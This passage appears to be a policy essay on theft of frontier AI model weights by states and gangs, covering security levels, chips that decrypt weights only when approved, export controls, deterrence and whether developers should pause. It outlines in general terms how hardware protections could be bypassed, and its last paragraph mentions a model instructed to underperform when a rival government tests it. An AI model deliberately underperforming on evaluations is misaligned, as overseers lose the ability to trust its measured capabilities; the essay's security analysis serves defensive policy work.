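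In 2026, however, an American thief would usually gain little from stealing a Chinese model, because American developers mostly had better ones already. An unreleased Chinese model with some unusual strength would be more worth stealing. If China took the lead, the United States, with about nine times as much compute, would gain a great deal from stealing China's best model, and SL5 would matter at least as much for Chinese developers as for American ones.

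The Chinese government doesn't need an OC5 operation to get a Chinese company's weights. RAND notes that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief working in secret, and that companies find it much harder to protect their weights if intelligence services use the power of the state against them at home. A government that already controls the country's data centres and can order a company to hand over its model can have both the weights and large amounts of compute without stealing anything.

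## What defenders can do about a thief with data centres

A company can do little to keep its weights from its own government, but the two together have several ways to deal with a foreign thief. A product of four numbers shows where each of them acts:

expected stolen copies = n × p × q × N

Deterrence lowers n, the number of attempts over some period, and security lowers p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Hardware that ties the weights to approved chips lowers q, the chance that the thief can then run the stolen model. Chip controls lower N, the number of copies the thief's chips can run.

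In an earlier example, gangs made 30 attempts with a 1% chance of success each, and states made three with a 20% chance each. Suppose that q is 1, each gang can run 28 copies, and each state has as many chips as China. The expected number of copies is then about 8 for the gangs and about 660,000 for the states. A defence that stops only gangs barely changes the total, although 8 copies might be enough for someone designing a pathogen.

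### Lowering the chance of theft

A company can buy or build most of the protection it needs against a gang, but to defend against a state it also needs help from its own government, including classified warnings about current operations. IFP adds that companies have too little reason to pay for this protection. A backdoor that a foreign state plants for use in a future war doesn't reduce the company's peacetime profits, and a company that invests heavily in security will fall behind competitors that don't.

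*America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes a flaw that could expose the hidden reasoning of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers reported it in May 2026, and the companies had still not fixed it when the researchers' paper came out in August. The flaw helped distillers rather than weight thieves, but it shows that a known vulnerability can go unfixed for months.

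IFP's proposal, written by people who also devised RAND's security levels, calls for a government-backed programme to make SL5 possible within two to three years. The White House would coordinate the programme. The defence research agency DARPA would develop ways to harden AI companies' software, and other agencies would help screen their staff. Every quarter, the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them with zero-days, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials. The government would also study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, build small prototypes that can serve models but not pre-train them, and then build full-scale centres. It would own the full-scale centres and run them with private partners, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

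The full-scale centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's data centres, so the sum is not unusual for this industry.

IFP calls the goal "optionality", meaning that the government and the companies would have the tools ready and could decide later whether to use them. Thiergart said in 2025 that the field was not on track to have even that option. As IFP points out, developing the tools doesn't slow AI progress, but they give no protection until someone switches them on, and research is slower once they are in use.

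The timetable may also be too optimistic. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. The prototypes would help sooner, because IFP also wants to use them as secure emergency storage for models that turn out to be dangerous after training. The post also warns that government involvement carries its own risks. One follows from the design, which would put the most capable models in government-owned buildings.

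### Weights that run only on approved chips

If the stolen file were useless on the thief's chips, it wouldn't matter how many the thief had. In outline, such a system works like this:

1. The developer stores the weights only in encrypted form.
2. The manufacturer builds a secret key into every chip.
3. Before running the model, a chip uses its secret key to sign a statement of its identity and the software on it.
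4. The developer's server checks the statement against a list of approved chips. If it matches, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only that chip can open.
5. The chip decrypts the weights internally and never writes them out unencrypted.

A thief who copies the file from storage gets a terabyte of noise.

Nobody has a complete system of this kind that could withstand a state. Its parts would include confidential computing, to protect weights in use, and a tamper-proof hardware module to hold them. *AI Security Priorities* lists both among the field's ten most important tasks. IFP wants public funding to develop such hardware at least to the stage of testing under realistic conditions. It also notes that the American government has been reluctant to share some of its anti-tamper technology.

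Opening a well-designed chip to extract its secrets takes a specialised laboratory, which would stop nearly every gang. A state may have the laboratory and thousands of similar chips to practise on. It also has to succeed only once, because a decrypted copy of the weights runs on any suitable chip. If breaking the protection cost $100 million, that would be about $3.6 million per copy for a gang with 28 copies and about $90 per copy for China, with 1.1 million.

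A state could also bypass the chip by stealing the decryption key, bribing someone who can add chips to the approved list, or taking the weights during training, when many thousands of chips are constantly updating them. Tying weights to hardware would add valuable security, but it would not make theft harmless.

### Limiting how many copies the thief can run

Chip controls do almost nothing to stop a gang, which can rent the sixteen chips it needs, but a state needs hundreds of thousands, and that many are hard to buy unnoticed. The next table applies different controls to China's estimated chip stock at the end of 2025, assuming that 30% of it serves the stolen model on long inputs.

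| China's chips | H100e | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 2.0 million | 1.1 million |
| Without smuggled chips | 1.3 million | 720,000 |
| Without any imported or smuggled chips | 0.9 million | 480,000 |
| With three million H200s added | 5.0 million | 2.7 million |

Perfect export controls would have more than halved the number of copies China could run, but China would still have had about 17,000 times as many as the gang. Large-scale exports would have had a bigger effect, increasing the number. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated the effect of exporting three million H200s for 2026.

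Export controls also act slowly. A thief can copy a file in hours, but the controls take years to affect a country's stock of chips and don't remove those already delivered. Rented chips are an exception, because access to them can be cut off quickly. If Chinese companies lost the American compute they rent, perhaps a million H100 equivalents, they would have to move some of their work to chips in China, leaving fewer to run the stolen model.

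American policy has not been steady enough to show what sustained controls can do. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that the rules, particularly towards China, have swung from one extreme to the other. Washington stopped sales of the H20 in 2025, but by 2026 Beijing was holding up imports of the more powerful H200.

A state can respond to export controls by making its own chips and using them better. In his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes AscendGYM, a Chinese benchmark for using AI to write faster low-level programs for Huawei's chips. He considers it especially important because export controls push Chinese organisations onto that hardware. If such programs halved the compute each copy needs, China could run about 960,000 copies on the 0.9 million H100e in the table's third row, nearly as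 many as it could with its actual stock. This would take years, and China could apply the same improvements to the Huawei chips it has now, so the controls would still reduce the number of copies it could run.

### The control on exporting weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The training run of 100,000 chips described earlier would have used three times that many. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the rule as rescinded, while Reddie calls the category "currently not enforced".

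No general rule had replaced it by June 2026, when the Commerce Department used a narrower tool, a confidential "is informed" notice to Anthropic. The notice required the company to have a licence to give foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Reddie, officials had heard from Amazon about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help hackers. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the company withdrew both models on 12 June and objected that the directive didn't specify the government's concerns. Two weeks later Commerce let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that it lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

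The letter was mainly about access to the models' answers. According to Harvard Law Review, selling answers probably doesn't count as an export, because customers never see the weights, architecture or source code, but giving someone the weights themselves probably does release controlled technology. Commerce could therefore probably use another such letter to stop a company from sending its weights to a foreign data centre.

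Requiring a licence to export model weights could keep them out of countries whose governments might seize them, and give prosecutors another charge against an employee or reseller who passes them on. It would do little to stop a foreign intelligence service, which wouldn't apply for a licence and whose officers seldom stand trial in the victim's country. Someone with a stolen copy of Fable 5 could also have kept using it during the 18 days when Anthropic's customers could not.

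### Deterring the theft

Deterrence is meant to make the attempt a bad bet. For a thief who weighs costs and benefits, a theft is worth attempting if

pV > K + aL

V is the value of the weights to the thief, K is the cost of the operation, a is the chance that the victim's government identifies and punishes the thief, and L is the thief's loss from the punishment.

Suppose the weights are worth $20 billion to a state with many chips, and an operation to steal them costs $1 billion and has a 10% chance of success. The expected gain is $2 billion, or $1 billion after costs, so the expected punishment has to exceed $1 billion to deter the theft. If the chance of punishment is 50%, the punishment has to cost the state more than $2 billion. Better security that cut the chance of success to 5% would remove the expected profit without any threat of punishment. Limiting the state to a tenth as many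 chips would also remove it, if that reduced the value of the weights to $2 billion. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a compute-rich state is the hardest thief to deter. The weights are worth more to it, and it may also be better able to withstand punishment or retaliate.

Defenders also have to threaten states differently from gangs. Police can arrest gang members who travel to a country that cooperates with them, but a gang that stays hidden has little else to lose. A state has more to lose, because sanctions can hurt its trade, diplomatic relations and companies abroad.

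According to *AI Security Priorities*, the United States has so far neither said how it would respond to stolen weights nor given any office the job of deciding. The paper recommends a detailed, mostly secret internal policy and a short public statement that leaves some doubt about the exact response. By its assessment, the government can usually tell who carried out a major cyber operation but finds it harder to prove this in public. It also warns that a public statement naming AI models as strategic assets would tell other states that the models are valuable and perhaps poorly guarded.

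An agreement could serve a similar purpose, but few details are available yet. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, Donald Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's record of the meeting adds little detail (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*).

### Threatening the data centres

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, relies on a harsher measure, the threat of sabotage between great powers. It calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction. A superpower that stole a model would risk sabotage of its data centres if it tried to use the model to dominate others. In this scheme, weight security is mainly meant to keep models from rogue actors, whom such threats don't restrain.

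Rivals can't deter the use of a stolen model unless they can detect it. Satellite images can reveal a huge new data centre, but they can't show that a file was copied or whether a data centre is running a stolen model. The thief also doesn't need to serve the model from a single large site. The 30% case for China would take more than seven centres the size of Horinger, so a rival trying to stop it would have to disable several, which would also disrupt the ordinary businesses that depend on them.

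Stolen weights soon go out of date, so a thief that wants a lasting advantage has to train successors. That takes large clusters of tightly connected chips, which rivals can watch and attack. The threat of attack may therefore help deter a bid for dominance, but it offers little protection against a few months of hacking or weapons research with the stolen model, because few governments would bomb a nuclear power to stop that.

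### Should a developer stop until its weights are safe?

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy implied that the company would stop developing more capable models if it could not protect them well enough. At the policy's highest thresholds, this meant protecting the weights from state-backed programmes. Version 3.0 removed the implied promise to stop even if other developers did not, and turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It also committed the company to publishing risk reports and a roadmap of goals it thought it could reach. AI Lab Watch, which tracks companies' safety practices, had predicted that developers would probably abandon their security plans because of the cost.

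Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, defended the change with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Security against the best-resourced states would force a company to slow down drastically, perhaps for years.
2. Other companies would not slow down with it, and some would treat its pause as an opportunity.
3. A company that stopped alone would therefore give up a great deal and reduce the risk very little.

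Transformer quoted him as writing that the necessary measures "seem incompatible in any near term with being a high-velocity AI development company". He also thought the old policy distorted judgement, because staff felt pressure to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold that would force a pause.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024, and the SL5 Task Force doesn't expect developers to be ready before 2028. Even the British AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell products, said it had prioritized harder tests over better internet controls because AI was progressing so quickly. The conflict might ease if AI agents did most of the research inside an isolated network, since fewer people would then need access.

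The second premise is probably right about pauses that last years but too sweeping about shorter ones. In August 2026, after finding that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, OpenAI delayed the model, tightened security and paused some internal use without waiting for its competitors.

For theft, the third premise holds because a thief can choose its victim. If the leading company pauses and the next one is three months behind, the pause delays the thief by about three months, until the second company has a model as good as the leader's to steal. The delay would be longer if the leader were a year ahead.

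Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that America should not let its AI companies push the frontier until they are secure against states. The companies say they must advance quickly to stay ahead of China, and a lead would let them slow down later to make their models safe. But a state could steal an AI that automates research, which would leave the companies with "no lead to burn" on safety. Aschenbrenner had made much the same argument in the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness*.

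Harjas cites the Hacktron break-in at OpenAI as evidence that theft would be easy. The break-in reached source code but, as far as outsiders know, no weights. A state could do more than the three researchers behind it, so the premise is plausible but unproven.

Theft would not erase the victim's whole lead, because the victim keeps its chips, its staff and its next model. The earlier calculation of leads can show how much would remain. It assumed that the victim's internal model was seven months ahead and that the victim then worked at twice the old pace for a year. If the victim then stopped, the time the thief needed to catch up would be the lead divided by the thief's own pace.

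| Case | Victim's lead | Thief's pace | Months the victim could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft, thief at the old pace | 19 | 1 | 19 |
| No theft, thief speeds up with its own tools | 10 | 1.75 | 5.7 |
| Theft, thief short of chips for experiments | 13 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| Theft, thief matches the victim | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |

At worst, theft cuts the time available for safety work from 19 months to three and a half. If the thief would have sped up anyway, the time falls from nearly six months to three and a half. Harjas is right that theft would use up much of the time the race is supposed to gain, and the loss is largest where the thief has enough chips to keep up.

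This doesn't mean America should stop now. If the best American internal model is seven months ahead when America stops, a rival would catch up in seven months at the old pace, or in four at 1.75 times that pace. Even the six-month switch to SL5 that the SL5 Task Force is aiming for would use up most or all of the lead. A five-year stop would certainly lose it, even if Chinese developers slowed somewhat without new American models to imitate. This is the best argument for IFP's programme, because preparing now could make the later stop short enough to be worth it.

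Karnofsky and Harjas can both be right, because one is writing about a single company and the other about a country. If the government required every American developer to have the same security, no company would have to stop alone. China could still continue, unless it agreed to something similar.

The value of a lead in AI is still disputed. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the lead is in, how long it lasts, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. If a few months hardly matter, the United States can pause without losing much, and a theft that shortens its lead by a few months is also less of a disaster.

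### Could strong security do harm?

Security keeps powerful models in a few hands, which some people see as a danger in itself. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta publishes some of its models' weights, has called it "inherently problematic" to think that only "an extreme concentration of power" is safe, according to Transformer. A government-owned SL5 centre open only to a small vetted group might give a president or an agency sole control of the best AI in the world.

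Leaving the weights easy to steal is a poor way to spread power. A secret theft by a state gives the public nothing, and the thief is likely to be a government with data centres and few limits on how it uses them. Publishing the weights would spread power more widely, though those with the most chips would still gain most. A company can also guard its weights closely and sell access to everyone, but a single order can end that access. The confidential order in the June letter was enough to make Anthropic cut off all its customers.

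A rule that two people must approve every sensitive action restrains a rogue executive as well as a spy. It doesn't restrain a government that appoints both people, so courts, legislators or outside inspectors would need to see some of what happens inside. I think this objection counts strongly against handing the whole system to one agency, but only weakly against protecting the weights.

There is also an argument that security makes a race worse. A state that can neither see nor steal its rival's best model may overestimate it and rush to match or sabotage it. Developers also have more reason to race if they don't expect thieves to erase any lead they gain.

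Stolen weights would show the thief how good its rival's model is, but they would also improve the thief's own AI and may speed up its research, whereas counting another country's missiles doesn't add to one's own. A theft could also start a race. If a state stole a model that accelerated research, the victim's government might impose strict security on its developers and then push them to go faster, with a smaller lead and less time for caution. Developers have so far raced without any assurance that they could keep their weights from a state, which suggests that the fear of theft does little to slow them.

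Rival governments could learn about each other's models through inspections or limited access to run their own tests, which would be safer than theft. But it is hard to prove that the model provided is the owner's best and that the owner hasn't instructed it to underperform. Neither government is likely to take the other's word for this, so for now each may prefer to rely on its spies.
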